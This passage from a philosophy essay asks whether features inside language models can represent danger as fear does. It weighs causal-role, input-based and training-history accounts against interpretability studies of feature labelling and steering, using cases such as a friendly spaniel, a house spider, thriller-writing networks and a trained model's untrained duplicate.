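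The third premise is the most disputed. Theorists who explain content by its causes reject it, and so do those who think that fear is essentially a feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives an argument for it. A thermostat responds reliably to heat, but we wouldn't say it has the concept of heat. To grasp the concept red, a person has to know, for example, that what is red isn't also blue. Millière and Buckner raise a doubt about language models in particular, because Block's roles link sensory inputs to behaviour and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. This is less of a problem for the present proposal, which requires only that the network do something about the dog, such as advising a father to take the road.

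The fifth premise is the weakest. Even if effects matter, it doesn't follow that these effects make danger the formal object. Yetman's example of a street map provides some support. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printer had in stock. It represents the streets and not the ink, because the person using it does things that relate to the streets and nothing that relates to the ink. A feature may likewise carry information about alarming words, danger and much else, and its effects can help determine which of these it represents. Yetman doesn't apply the point to emotions, and the example doesn't show that effects could do this without help from causes.

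### Two networks that respond to the same passages

Suppose two language models are identical up to and including the layer where a certain feature occurs, so the feature has the same strength in both on every passage. In Network A, the later layers use it as in the father's case, so his answer contains a warning and a detour. In Network B, the later layers use it to write thriller prose, with shorter sentences, a creaking gate and descending mist. The father gets the same advice about the scooter as before, but in a more ominous tone.

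Both networks produce only text, so it may not be obvious that one treats the dog as dangerous and the other doesn't. A researcher could ask both to reply with a single word, "lane" or "road", and then increase the feature's activation. Network A would change its answer from "lane" to "road", and Network B wouldn't.

An account that relies only on inputs must give both features the same formal object. If the researcher runs the 1,000 passages from the earlier example through both networks, she will get the same percentages. Fodor's test also gives the same result for both, because it concerns how the feature's causes depend on one another, and the two networks have identical layers up to the feature. If Network B is a copy of Network A with its later layers retrained on thrillers, Prinz's account can't separate the features either, because the same texts first set up both. De Sousa's account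 can separate them, but only because his scenarios include responses.

On the causal-role account, danger can be the formal object of A's feature and not of B's. Suppose both networks process the sentence about the old spaniel that trots up wagging its tail, and the feature activates strongly in both. Network A outputs advice to keep away from a friendly dog, which is a mistake. Network B's output gives the spaniel a sinister shadow, which may be bad writing but isn't a mistake about the dog. B's feature may have some other formal object, such as the suspenseful, or none at all.

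A defender of inputs might answer that both networks contain the same danger detector and use it differently, just as a smoke detector wired to a disco lamp would still detect smoke. The two features do carry the same information about danger, since the same probe would work equally well on either, but carrying that information doesn't make an activation incorrect when there is no danger. The smoke detector, like the kitchen alarm, also had a designer, and the intuition is weaker for a feature that nobody designed. The example of the two networks doesn't refute the input account, but anyone who thinks that Network B makes no mistake about the spaniel has to look beyond inputs.

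The contrast also requires that B's feature change only the style of its thrillers. If the heroine sees the dog and climbs a gate, the feature has changed what she does about the danger and not just the prose. In an example of Block's, the belief "I am in danger of being run over" makes a person leap aside, but "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" might not, if Block has forgotten who he is. The effects of representing a danger depend on whom it threatens and how the system thinks of that person, so a danger to the heroine should affect the plot, while a danger to the father should affect the advice.

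Suppose a third network's feature is active almost entirely on harmless house spiders, but whenever it is active the network warns people, asks questions and suggests leaving the room. Judging by its inputs alone, we would probably label the feature "spiders". On the role account, its formal object is danger and it is nearly always wrong, which is what we ordinarily say about the fear of someone with a phobia.

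### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Interpretability researchers compared the two ways of describing a feature in 2025, for practical reasons. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, studied about 12,000 features from four language models. They had another model write labels for each feature from three kinds of evidence:

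- the texts on which the feature was most active;
- the words in the model's vocabulary that the feature's direction most favours or disfavours, according to the matrix the model uses to score possible next words;
- the words whose scores changed most when the researchers held the feature at a high value on 32 random passages.

The first kind concerns inputs and the other two concern outputs. Only the third involves intervening on the network.

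They then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and five that should not. The label passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

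Labels from inputs did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 per cent. Labels that combined all three kinds of evidence generally did best on both. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but it promoted words about war. Someone who read only the inputs would probably call it "competition", but reading the outputs as well might show them that it helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

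Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The two were similar in 41 cases. In 23 the output label was broader, in another 23 the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in the remaining 13 they had no clear relation. All these labels had already passed both tests, so the figures may not hold for features in general. But they do show that the thriller case is plausible, since a feature's inputs can suggest one description while its effects suggest another.

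The output labels are still not enough for the causal-role proposal, because they describe only the words that a feature promotes. A warning and a thriller might both use "danger", "run" and "blood", so Networks A and B could receive similar output labels. We would learn more about how each network treats the dog from a one-word choice between lane and road.

A second study, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), found that features tend to be closely tied to the model's input or to its output, but seldom to both. The researchers sampled 100 autoencoder features from every layer of two versions of Gemma 2, or 2,600 features from the smaller version and 4,200 from the larger. For each feature, they listed the 20 words that its direction most favours. The input score was the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating words that were also on this list. For the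 output score, they strongly raised the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the model became to continue with a word from the list. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third mostly had the reverse.

One early feature, for instance, was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about five in a million. Raising it moderately had no visible effect, but raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". A later feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and raising it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. If features that respond to danger are this separate from features that produce warnings, a researcher who finds the first kind can't assume she has found the second.

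However, a feature with an output score near zero can still have a role, because the score only measures whether the feature promotes the words on its own list. With the "primary" feature raised, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", which is a way of treating the text as containing that word. An early danger feature might likewise affect the advice only by activating later features. Lowering the early feature and then asking the father's question would reveal this effect, which the score would miss.

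Arad and colleagues found that output scores were useful for steering. On a standard test of steering methods, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 gave results of 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the test's original report. They base their claim of a two- to threefold improvement on this comparison. But their own rerun without filtering scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering alone improved the results by a factor of about 1.9 at the first layer and 1.2 at the second. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reported that choosing features only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model towards it. Both studies found evidence that correlation is a poor guide to effects, which supports the fourth premise of the argument but does not affect the fifth.

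### Whether the proposal is circular

The proposal explains what it is to have danger as a formal object in terms of treating things as dangerous, so it may seem circular. It would be circular if being dangerous were a matter of being feared, but not if danger is understood as likely harm. Deonna and Teroni point out that talk of correct and incorrect emotions fits many accounts of values, but not the crude view that a thing is dangerous if and only if somebody is afraid of it.

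The phrase "treat as" is harder to defend. Block insists that a role theory can't use the meanings of states to describe their roles, because the roles are supposed to explain the meanings. Treating a dog as dangerous sounds like acting on the thought that it is dangerous, and a warning is a warning only because of what its words mean. But those words get their meaning from English, so a researcher can recognise a warning without assuming anything about the content of a feature inside the model. Warning, checking, avoiding and weighing harm more heavily form a pattern because each would help if the thing were likely to hurt someone. The researcher uses the concept of danger to describe this pattern, but the network could produce it without having a thought about danger.

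The same pattern might fit another property just as well. A company could train a chatbot to be careful about anything that might lead to a complaint. Raising the relevant feature would then produce warnings, questions and safer alternatives, much as raising a danger feature would. To tell the two apart, a researcher could offer the model a choice between a plan that risks an injury for which nobody would blame the company and a harmless plan that customers tend to complain about. Danger is the better description if raising the feature moves the model away from the first plan, and risk of complaint is the better description if it moves the model away from the second. The description "treats it as dangerous" can therefore be tested, although some rival descriptions might survive every test anyone thinks of.

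### Whether a causal role leaves room for error

If what a feature does determines its standard, it is hard to see how the feature could ever do the wrong thing. Ruyant makes a similar point about maps in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, but that would be impossible if use alone determined what a map represents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul Kripke argues more generally that a speaker's dispositions determine what she would do with a word, not what she should do with it. Millière and Buckner conclude that neither typical causes nor use can explain error on its own, so they also appeal to function.

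The objection, as it stands, overlooks that the role belongs to the feature in general, while correctness concerns a particular activation. If the feature regularly makes the network treat things as dangerous, then when it activates strongly for a harmless spaniel, the network treats the spaniel as dangerous. The feature's effects don't make the spaniel dangerous, so the activation is incorrect. The standard of correctness also doesn't depend on the network's success. Yetman notes that a person who always holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, even though it is still a map.

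But when the feature's effects vary, the disjunction problem arises for them as it did for its causes. Suppose the feature leads to warnings and detours in 95 cases out of 100 and only adds exclamation marks in the other five. We might call the five cases failures, or say that the feature's role is to produce either caution or emphasis, and counting cases won't settle which is right. The feature's present causal role can explain how it is wrong about a dog, but not how it fails to do its job. To explain that, we seem to need a purpose, which the feature's training might supply.

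An extreme case shows that effects are probably not enough even for the first kind of error. Suppose a feature activates at random, but always makes the network issue warnings when it does. Under the proposal, its formal object is danger and it is right only by luck. Deonna and Teroni would disagree, because they think a state must be sensitive to evidence of danger for danger to be its standard. The random feature seems more like a faulty siren than a state that could be mistaken about a dog. A defender of causal role can reply that a role includes causes too, and require that evidence of danger at least sometimes activate the feature. This amendment is sensible, and it doesn't bring back the problem of the two networks, because both of their features would meet the requirement and still differ in their effects.

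### When the rest of the network changes

A feature's effects depend on the layers after it, and companies often retrain their models. Training a chatbot to give shorter answers with fewer caveats will slightly change the feature's causal role, even if its direction and the passages that activate it stay the same, so its formal object might seem to change with every update.

Role theories of meaning have long faced this objection. Block asks whether two people mean the same by TIGER if only one of them would infer DANGEROUS from it, and whether that inference differs in kind from the one to ANIMAL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* gives the general argument that if some of an expression's inferential connections are part of its meaning, then all of them are, so changing any one changes the meaning. Block (1996) observes in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that it is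 then difficult to understand how anyone could change their mind. Block lists three replies. We can treat sameness of meaning as a matter of degree, add a second factor that ties the expression to the world, or accept that changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings are not really different.

A well-known difficulty with appealing to degrees is that we can't count the inferences two people share without knowing when an inference of mine is the same as one of yours. That seems to require shared concepts. The difficulty is less serious for features, because researchers can identify the relevant effects from outside the model. Suppose they ask a model 100 questions about risky choices. Raising the feature moves the answer towards the safer option on 80 of them before the update and on 74 afterwards. We can reasonably say that the feature's formal object is still danger. If the figure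 is 3 after retraining on thrillers, we would no longer say so. At 35 there may be no right answer, but that is no more awkward than the lack of a sharp line between being a little cautious and being afraid.

An update might also hide a role without removing it. If the company forbids all warnings, the feature might still make the model recommend the road. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, notes that a thought's role includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances, so we should count what the feature would do in response to questions that nobody has asked. We should keep the network's weights fixed when we do this, because some set of later layers could connect any feature to warnings, and every feature would then have danger as its formal object.

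If an update removes all of these effects, the role account implies that the feature has lost its formal object, even if its activity is unchanged. Some people will find this hard to accept, but the same consequence lets the account distinguish Network A from the copy retrained on thrillers, so its defenders can't easily reject that consequence.

### A creature whose emotions are inverted

Besides influencing what people do, human fear has a characteristic feeling that seems suited to danger. A 2024 paper on the non-arbitrary link between feeling and value uses an emotionally inverted creature to raise a problem for theories that leave this out. Feeling, motivation and value normally go together in us, but we can imagine more than one way in which they might not.

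| Creature | What triggers the state | What it feels like | What it leads to | Formal object, judging by typical causes | Formal object, judging by effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | danger | dread | escape | danger | danger |
| Inverted feeling | danger | delight | escape | danger | danger |
| Inverted motivation | danger | dread | approach | danger | not danger |

The creature with inverted feelings is overjoyed when a tiger appears, and runs away. On the role account, its state has the same formal object as our fear. Many people would think this leaves something out, because delight seems the wrong way to feel about a tiger, not just an unusual one. The creature with inverted motivation is filled with dread and walks towards the tiger. On the role account, danger is not the formal object of its state, though it is tempting to say that the creature is afraid and behaves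 oddly.

The second creature is perhaps easier to deal with. A role includes more than the direction in which a creature walks. If it expects to be hurt, watches the tiger's claws and raises an arm to protect its throat, most of the role is still there, and it may be approaching as a soldier under orders would. If instead it expects no harm and guards against none, only the feeling remains, and it is much less clear that the state has to do with danger. Dread is unpleasant, but so are grief and shame, so unpleasantness alone doesn't tie a state to danger.

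Another reply draws on Deonna and Teroni, who think that the feeling of an emotion is a feeling of readiness to act. To feel fear, on their view, is roughly to feel one's body getting ready to deal with a threat. If they are right, feeling and motivation can't be separated as completely as the table suggests. The overjoyed creature would have to feel its body preparing to flee, and that would not be much like delight. This reply depends on a disputed theory of feeling, but it would explain why the link seems non-arbitrary.

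Even if neither reply works, the objection has limited force against the proposal about networks. It gives a reason to doubt that a causal role is enough for fear, because fear may require a feeling of the right kind. But the proposal is about what makes danger the standard for a feature, and Network A's activation about the spaniel would be incorrect whether or not it felt like anything.

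## What training selected a feature to do

A feature's present causal role explains how the feature can be wrong about a friendly dog, but it doesn't single out any of the feature's effects as its function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because animals have hearts today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise played no part in this. Training may give a feature a function in much the same way. On this proposal, a feature's formal object is the condition under which its effects do what training selected them to do, and the feature errs when it is active and that condition doesn't hold.

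A feature might lead to warnings and detours in 95 cases out of 100 and only add exclamation marks in the other five. If training strengthened it because the warnings kept people from harm, the five cases are failures, and would be even if there were fifty. Warnings keep people from harm only when someone is in danger, so danger would be the feature's formal object.

### Fear as a product of selection

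Carolyn Price takes this approach to emotions. Her chapter *Fearing Fluffy* (2006) concerns the content of emotional appraisals, the evaluations with which emotions begin. Price (2006), in *Affect without Object*, gives two conditions that a state must meet to have content:

- The mechanisms that produce the state have the function of ensuring a certain response whenever some condition C holds.
- States of that kind normally carry the information that C holds.

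A state occurs "normally" here when it occurs in the way that helped states of its kind to persist, and Price allows that this may be rare. Fear could therefore concern threats even if most fears were false alarms. That conclusion is hard to reach from an account based on typical causes.

Price thinks that a fearful appraisal both registers a threat and sets a goal. In one of her examples, Clark panics on an aeroplane and spends the flight curled up in his seat. His appraisal registers, roughly, that he is stuck in a flimsy container high above the ground, and sets him the goal of not getting injured. It concerns his whole situation, because curling up would protect him whatever the source of injury. By contrast, Annie is angry with her colleague Bill for telephoning her in the evening, and her appraisal has to concern Bill because its function is to make her deal with him in particular.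 A model's warning might similarly be about the dog and not the scooter because, to help, it has to concern whatever is likely to do the harm.

Scarantino's *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* makes purpose part of what an emotion is by defining emotions as systems that control action by giving some goals priority over others. Scarantino imagines two men who meet an escaped tiger at a circus. Both believe it is dangerous and want to get away. One, a bank employee, forgets where the exit is, tramples on a child and climbs a small tree within the tiger's reach. The other, a special-forces soldier, remembers the exit and picks the child up on his way there. Their beliefs and desires are the same, but only the first man is afraid. Scarantino argues that this is because the goal of reaching safety has taken control of his attention, memory and body.

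Scarantino argues that fear has the function of achieving safety while correlating with danger. He defines a thing's function as the past effects that explain why it exists now, so he is claiming that evolution kept fear because it got our ancestors to safety when they were in danger. Prinz had given fear only the function of detecting danger, which invited the objection that evolution preserves traits for their effects. Scarantino answers that the effect is safety, rather than just an end to the unpleasant feeling, because someone who meets a tiger doesn't look for a pill to end the feeling.

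Scarantino concludes that fear is "defective in the absence of danger". This could mean that the fear has malfunctioned, like a smoke alarm with a flat battery, or that it is mistaken even though it may be working properly, like an alarm set off by toast. Most mistaken fears are of the second kind. The walker's fear of the spaniel did everything that fear evolved to do, in a situation where it was of no use.

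### One state for danger and response

Tom Cochrane's *The Emotional Mind* (2018) links detection to response even more closely. According to Hatzimoysis (2024), in *Valent Representation*, Cochrane builds emotions out of states that have the function of detecting some condition and that directly trigger a response tending to increase or decrease it. Cochrane draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who used the term "pushmi-pullyu representations" for states that both describe a situation and direct behaviour.

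Some animals clearly have single states that both carry information and direct action. A small burrowing clam, for example, feeds near the surface of the sand, digs deeper when it detects chemicals from crabs that are eating other clams, and comes back up when the chemicals fade. We have no reason to posit one state in the clam for the presence of crabs and another for digging. But Hatzimoysis, who disclaims any expertise in biology, doubts that such states explain much beyond the simplest organisms. Rattlesnakes, prairie dogs and canyon wrens, among others, can apparently retain the information without acting on the directive, which they couldn't do if the two were inseparable.

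A language model that can tell one person how to avoid the bulls and another where to run with them is more like the prairie dog than the clam. A feature that made the model steer everybody away from every danger would be useless to the second person, and training on requests like his would tend to break the link between the feature and that response. The doubt also bears on Scarantino, who holds that an emotion represents a fact and a goal at once, though he allows for flexibility, since a man who wants to hit his boss may drop the idea for the sake of his career. The proposal about features can avoid the problem if a feature's function is to supply information about danger to later layers, which could use it differently for different requests.

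### Functions from learning

Neural networks did not evolve by natural selection, but Nicholas Shea's theory of representation also allows a system to acquire functions during its own existence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists three processes that Shea thinks can give a disposition a function by stabilising it: natural selection, the disposition's contribution to the organism's survival, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of the same kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. A frog that snaps at small black things in the air therefore fails when it catches a pellet, because catching food stabilised the snapping.

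Williams suggests looking for a language model's successes in its training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also treats training as a form of selection, and assigns a function to a configuration of weights according to its role in reducing the network's errors. The training program reduces errors by gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates how the error would change if the weight were slightly larger, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

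We can follow one weight, *w*, that connects a fear feature to the score for a word of warning coming next. Let *f* be the feature's strength on a passage and *p* the probability that the network gives to a warning. Let *y* be 1 if a warning does come next and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual measure of error and a step size of 0.1, the change in the weight is

Δ*w* = 0.1 × (*y* − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose *f* is 2 and *p* is 0.3. If a warning follows, *w* rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14. If none follows, *w* falls by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06. When warnings follow half of such passages, *w* grows by 0.04 on average. When warnings follow 30 per cent of the passages, the rises and falls cancel. On a passage where the feature is inactive, *f* is 0 and *w* doesn't change.

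The connection's strength therefore depends on what happened when the feature was active, which is the kind of history that Shea's account requires. The analogy with natural selection is imperfect, though. Selection works on variants that have already had some effect, but the formula gives the same rise of 0.14 when *w* is 0 and the feature has never affected the output, so the first step strengthens the connection before it has produced any benefit. This matters less after thousands of steps. By then the weight has reached its size partly because it kept improving the predictions, and it would have shrunk if it had made them worse.

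Gradient descent doesn't give every feature a function. Williams repeats an example of Shea's in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of colours happens to match something in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to the colours, so they represent nothing. The same goes for properties that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Such cases are more likely in larger models, which have more spurious correlations between their activations and whatever property a researcher is looking for, according to a mathematical result cited in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026). To find out whether training kept a feature for its effects, one could remove it from each copy of the network saved during training and see whether errors increase. Testing only the current network would give weaker evidence, since a feature might be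 useful now for something that training never rewarded.

### What a warning costs

Selection for useful warnings would not give the feature harm as its formal object. Suppose a chatbot's training assigns a penalty of 1 to each warning, because warnings take time to read and annoy people, and a penalty of 20 to each harm that occurs without one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a warning always prevents the harm. If the chance of harm is *p*, the average penalty for staying silent is 20*p*. Warning has the lower average penalty when 20*p* is greater than 1, or when the chance of harm exceeds 5 per cent.

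In 100 messages about loose dogs, each with a 10 per cent chance of a bite, warning every time gives a loss of 100 and never warning gives an expected loss of 200. Training will therefore favour a feature that leads to a warning every time, although about ninety of the warnings concern dogs that would have bitten nobody. If the feature's formal object were harm, it would be wrong about nine times in ten while doing what training favoured. If the formal object is a risk of more than 5 per cent, all 100 activations are correct. At a 3 per cent chance, warning every time would still give a loss of 100, never warning would give an expected loss of only 60, and an activation would be a mistake. Risk is closer to what we mean by "dangerous" than by "harmful", since a dog that bites one passer-by in ten is dangerous even on a day when it bites no one.

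Price might describe this feature as closer to apprehension than to fear. On her account, fear registers a threat that is already there, while an apprehensive mood registers that a threat is more likely than usual to arise. Bordini and Torrengo, in *Frightening Times*, object that this ties fear too closely to the present. In their example, Jack has broken the law and believes that the police are on their way. The arrest is still to come, but it is natural to say that he fears it and is not merely apprehensive. They hold that fear looks to the future even when its object is present. This fits the dog well, since it is in the lane now and any bite would come later. Price's distinction could still be useful for networks. A feature that produced no warnings itself, but made the danger feature easier to activate for the rest of a conversation, would come closest to an apprehensive mood.

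If the loss for each warning rises to 5, warning is better than silence only when 20*p* is greater than 5, so the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Warning about all 100 dogs would give a total loss of 500, while silence would still give 200. An activation that was correct before would now seem to be an error, although the dog is no different.

The formal object has changed if we define it as a risk above a particular percentage, but no single percentage was the standard even before the change. For a harm with a penalty of 200, such as a serious injury, a warning with a penalty of 1 was already worthwhile at any chance above 0.5 per cent. The standard was the expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the penalty, and the higher penalty for warnings has only moved the cut-off from 1 to 5. This resembles the earlier difficulty about whether a shih tzu is dangerous enough to fear. A vet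 and the parent of a toddler draw the line in different places, but we don't usually say that they mean different things by "dangerous".

Which part of the network applies the cut-off also matters. Suppose the feature's strength equals the expected harm, which is 2 for each of the dogs, and a later layer issues a warning when the strength exceeds the cut-off. After the penalty for warning rises, the network stops warning about these dogs, but the feature is still 2 and still accurate, because only the later layer has changed. If the feature instead stops activating below the new cut-off, it has become a detector of serious danger, which seems to me a change of degree. With a high enough penalty, the function would disappear altogether. At 25, for example, a warning would never be worthwhile, because even a certain harm has a penalty of only 20, and training would tend to weaken the connection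 between the feature and warnings.

### Prediction and conduct

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages, and only the second resembles the example of the dogs. In the first, called pre-training, the network predicts the next token in many texts, and its error depends only on the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Williams points out that this stage does not penalise a false or foolish continuation if it is the likely one.

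A fear feature can reduce prediction errors by anticipating frightened text. When a man in a story sees a house spider and drops his cup, the next sentence may well describe him screaming, so a feature that makes "scream" more probable can improve the prediction. On this account the activation is correct, though the spider is harmless, and the feature's formal object would be something like upcoming frightened text. An inspector's calm note about a widening crack in a dam would not warrant activation if the rest of the report is equally calm.

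But prediction might also select a feature for responding to danger. In a story where children run onto a frozen lake on the first warm day of March, the words may be cheerful and nobody may be afraid. A network that predicts well will still assign a higher probability to text in which the ice cracks. A feature that was active for thin ice, gas leaks and savage dogs would help it predict many stories in which someone is likely to come to harm. Pre-training could therefore produce one feature for frightened writing and another for danger, or a single feature that does some of each job.

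The later stage trains the model's conduct. In the version Williams describes, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward for further training. If reviewers prefer the answer that tells the father about the loose dog, and the feature contributes to such answers, training may strengthen the feature because it promotes caution. The feature's response to the house spider would then be an error, because an answer that told a user to leave the house over a spider would score poorly, however frightened the user sounded.

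A feature could keep an earlier function after it acquires a new one, much as feathers that help a bird fly still keep it warm. If the feature still makes frightened stories more convincing and also produces warnings, there may be no single answer to whether its activation on the spider is correct, because the activation is correct as a guide to how the story continues but incorrect as a reason for caution. Experiments would have to show whether later training gives old features new functions, since the philosophical account doesn't settle it.

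### Dangers in a model that handles only text

If what a feature represents, or answers to, depends on the tasks for which training selected it, then a language model that only exchanges text, and has never met a dog, may have no task that involves real danger. Williams calls this the challenge of text-boundedness and illustrates it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands communicate by telegraph, and a very clever octopus listens in on the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its replies about coconuts are sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it does not understand the word.

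Williams replies that the model's tasks depend on what drove its training, and that a model can produce text as a way of doing a task that is about something else. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard. A model that kept answering "Warsaw" would still succeed at predicting what people write, but it would fail at saying what the capital is. Williams argues that a model with only pre-training has the first task. Training on human preferences can give a model the second, because reviewers reject false or unhelpful answers, so the truth of its answers helps shape it.

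The corresponding case for danger is a footbridge that everyone describes as safe but that has rusted through since its last inspection. A model that recommends the bridge has correctly predicted how people describe it, but has failed if its task is to keep walkers from harm. The reviewers don't know about the rust either, so they would have rewarded the recommendation. If they also believed that some harmless food additive was poisonous, they would have rewarded warnings about it. One could therefore say that training selected the feature to respond to whatever reviewers *think* is dangerous. Since the reward came from a second network, one could even say that training selected the feature to respond to whatever raises that network's score.

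But the reviewers prefer warnings about loose dogs because dogs bite people, and they would have found such warnings silly if dogs had never hurt anyone. The danger therefore influenced the training through their opinions, as a dog's danger influenced what the daughter learned through her father's shout. This is a good reply where the reviewers are mostly right. It's much weaker for the additive, where no danger contributed to their preference, and a model whose reviewers were wrong about most things would probably have a different standard from the one they intended.

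Williams also proposes a way to test which facts a model's success depends on, which we can adapt to danger. Falls on stairs injure far more people than sharks do, but people write about sharks in much more frightened terms. A researcher could adjust the feature's strength for sharks, stairs and many other things so that it followed the actual risks more closely, and then, in a separate run, so that it followed the tone of the writing more closely. If the first adjustment improved the model's safety advice more than the second, that would be evidence that the feature helps by tracking danger. For a model with only pre-training, the researcher would have to measure improvement in text prediction instead.

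An experiment on geography comes close to this. Chen and colleagues (2023) found directions in two language models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and pushed the activations for particular cities away from their true locations. The models became significantly worse at naming the country each city was in. Williams finds the result suggestive but notes two gaps. The models had no training on human preferences, so the experiment should have measured whether they gave the probable answer rather than the true one. The researchers also did not test the rival explanation that the models rely on which city names tend to occur near which country names.

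The challenge is less serious for a model that runs commands on a computer. If the model deletes a folder that somebody needed, the loss is real, and the model's training can depend on whether the folder is still there.

### Danger, harm or what calls for caution

Fodor thought that functions leave content undecided. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates this complaint with flies and small, dark flying things, the same pair that troubled Prinz's account of the frog. Williams replied that the nourishment in flies, not their colour, explains why the frog's snapping persisted. The same reasoning rules out some candidates for a fear feature's content, such as alarming words that had no bearing on whether a warning helped. It is less clear that it can separate danger from harm, or from whatever calls for caution.

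The 100 messages about dogs show the difficulty. Without warnings, about ten of the cases would end in a bite. Each dog might bite one passer-by in ten, or ten of the dogs might always bite and the other ninety never. The total penalty is 100 for warning and 200 for silence either way, and if the messages read the same, training will produce the same feature. All the dogs are dangerous in the first case, but in the second, ninety are as harmless as the spaniel, and all 100 activations are correct only if the formal object is the chance of harm *given what the message says*. One could also argue that the benefit came entirely from the ten cases in which a warning prevented a bite, so the formal object is impending harm. Price's notion of normality, which allows the normal case to be rare, might seem to support this.

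For the first group of dogs, I think the case for harm as the standard is weak. Training kept the feature because bites were frequent enough to be worth a warning, which is a fact about risk. It would have kept the same feature whichever ten walkers the dogs had been about to bite. For the second group, danger seems a better standard than the chance given the message. If some messages had mentioned a wagging tail, warnings about those dogs would have been wasted, and training would have reduced the feature's activity on them. When a message leaves out the tail, the feature can be active for a good reason and still be wrong about the dog, like the walker who believes her neighbour's lie about the spaniel.

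Whether something calls for caution depends on how disruptive the caution would be as well as on the risk, while danger depends only on the risk. A surgeon who asks a quick question during an operation faces risks as great as a student who asks it the night before, but a long warning would be far more disruptive for the surgeon. Researchers could vary how disruptive a warning would be while keeping the risk the same. If the feature's strength falls as the warning becomes more disruptive, training has probably shaped the feature to respond to what calls for caution. If its strength stays the same and the model merely leaves out the warning, danger is the better description, as it was for the feature that stayed at 2.

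Perhaps no such cases occurred in training, and everything dangerous in the training text also called for caution. If so, the training history alone would not settle which of the two descriptions is correct. The feature would still have a standard that it could fail to meet. The friendly spaniel is neither dangerous, nor about to do harm, nor a reason for caution, so a strong activation on it is an error under every candidate. The formal object of human fear may be no more definite, since philosophers have long argued over whether it is the dangerous or the fearsome.

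### A duplicate that nobody trained

If functions depend on history, two networks with identical weights could have different formal objects. Donald Davidson raised this problem for minds in 1987 with Swampman, an exact physical copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and so has no past. Landau and Keren explain that Swampman is a problem for theories that derive content from evolution, because his internal states are organised just like ours but nothing selected them. The corresponding network is one whose randomly chosen weights happen to match those of a trained model. This won't happen in practice, because even 1,000 weights with ten possible values each could be arranged in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and language models have billions of weights. Copying a trained model onto another computer doesn't produce such a network, because the copy's weights still come from the original's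 training.

The example still tests the theory. If a feature gets its formal object from what training selected it to do, the duplicate's fear feature has none. Yet the duplicate would warn the father about the loose dog in the same words as the trained model, and he would have just as much reason to listen. Cao observes that history-based accounts fit poorly with many people's intuitions about Swampman and with scientific practice, since psychologists and neuroscientists posit representations freely. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they study a finished network without asking how it got its weights.

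Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled representational content at first, but thinks he would begin to acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from the results. That is plausible for a man, who learns all the time, but a network with fixed weights would not acquire content this way, because answering questions does not change its weights. If its owners kept it in service because its warnings were useful, that might give a function to the network as a whole, but hardly to a single feature within it.

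A better reply separates two kinds of failure. The duplicate's activation on the spaniel is wrong for the reason the causal-role account gave, whatever the network's past. We need the history only to say that a feature has a job. Suppose a memory chip fault altered a few weights in both networks, so that their fear features no longer led to warnings and only added exclamation marks. We could say that the trained network's feature had broken, because it no longer did what training kept it for, but the duplicate's feature would only have changed.

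## The concept of fear, the representation of danger and being afraid

A chatbot that warns a father about a loose dog may treat the dog as dangerous without being afraid of it, as a vet might. A feature's causes, causal role and training can each help explain why it should be judged by whether something is dangerous, but that standard applies to a calm estimate of risk as well as to fear. A feature labelled "afraid" might instead represent the concept of fear, because much of the text that activates it will be about frightened people who are in no danger.

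### Three readings of one label

A man writes to a friend, "There's a spider in the bath and I can't go in." A feature labelled "afraid" is strongly active on his message. It might be any of these:

- A concept of fear, whose activation is correct if someone in the text is afraid. Here it is correct, because the man is afraid.
- A representation of danger, whose activation is correct if something in the text is dangerous. Here it is a mistake, because house spiders are harmless.
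- A state of fear, whose activation is correct if its particular object threatens something that its bearer cares about. The bearer is whoever is afraid, and on this reading that is not the man but the network, or something to do with the network. Here too the activation is a mistake.

Each reading has a condition of correctness, but only a state of fear has danger as its formal object, in the sense philosophers have used since Kenny. A formal object belongs to an attitude. The formal object of the walker's belief that the dog is dangerous is truth, and danger is only part of what she believes. But the formal object of her fear is danger, whatever she is afraid of.

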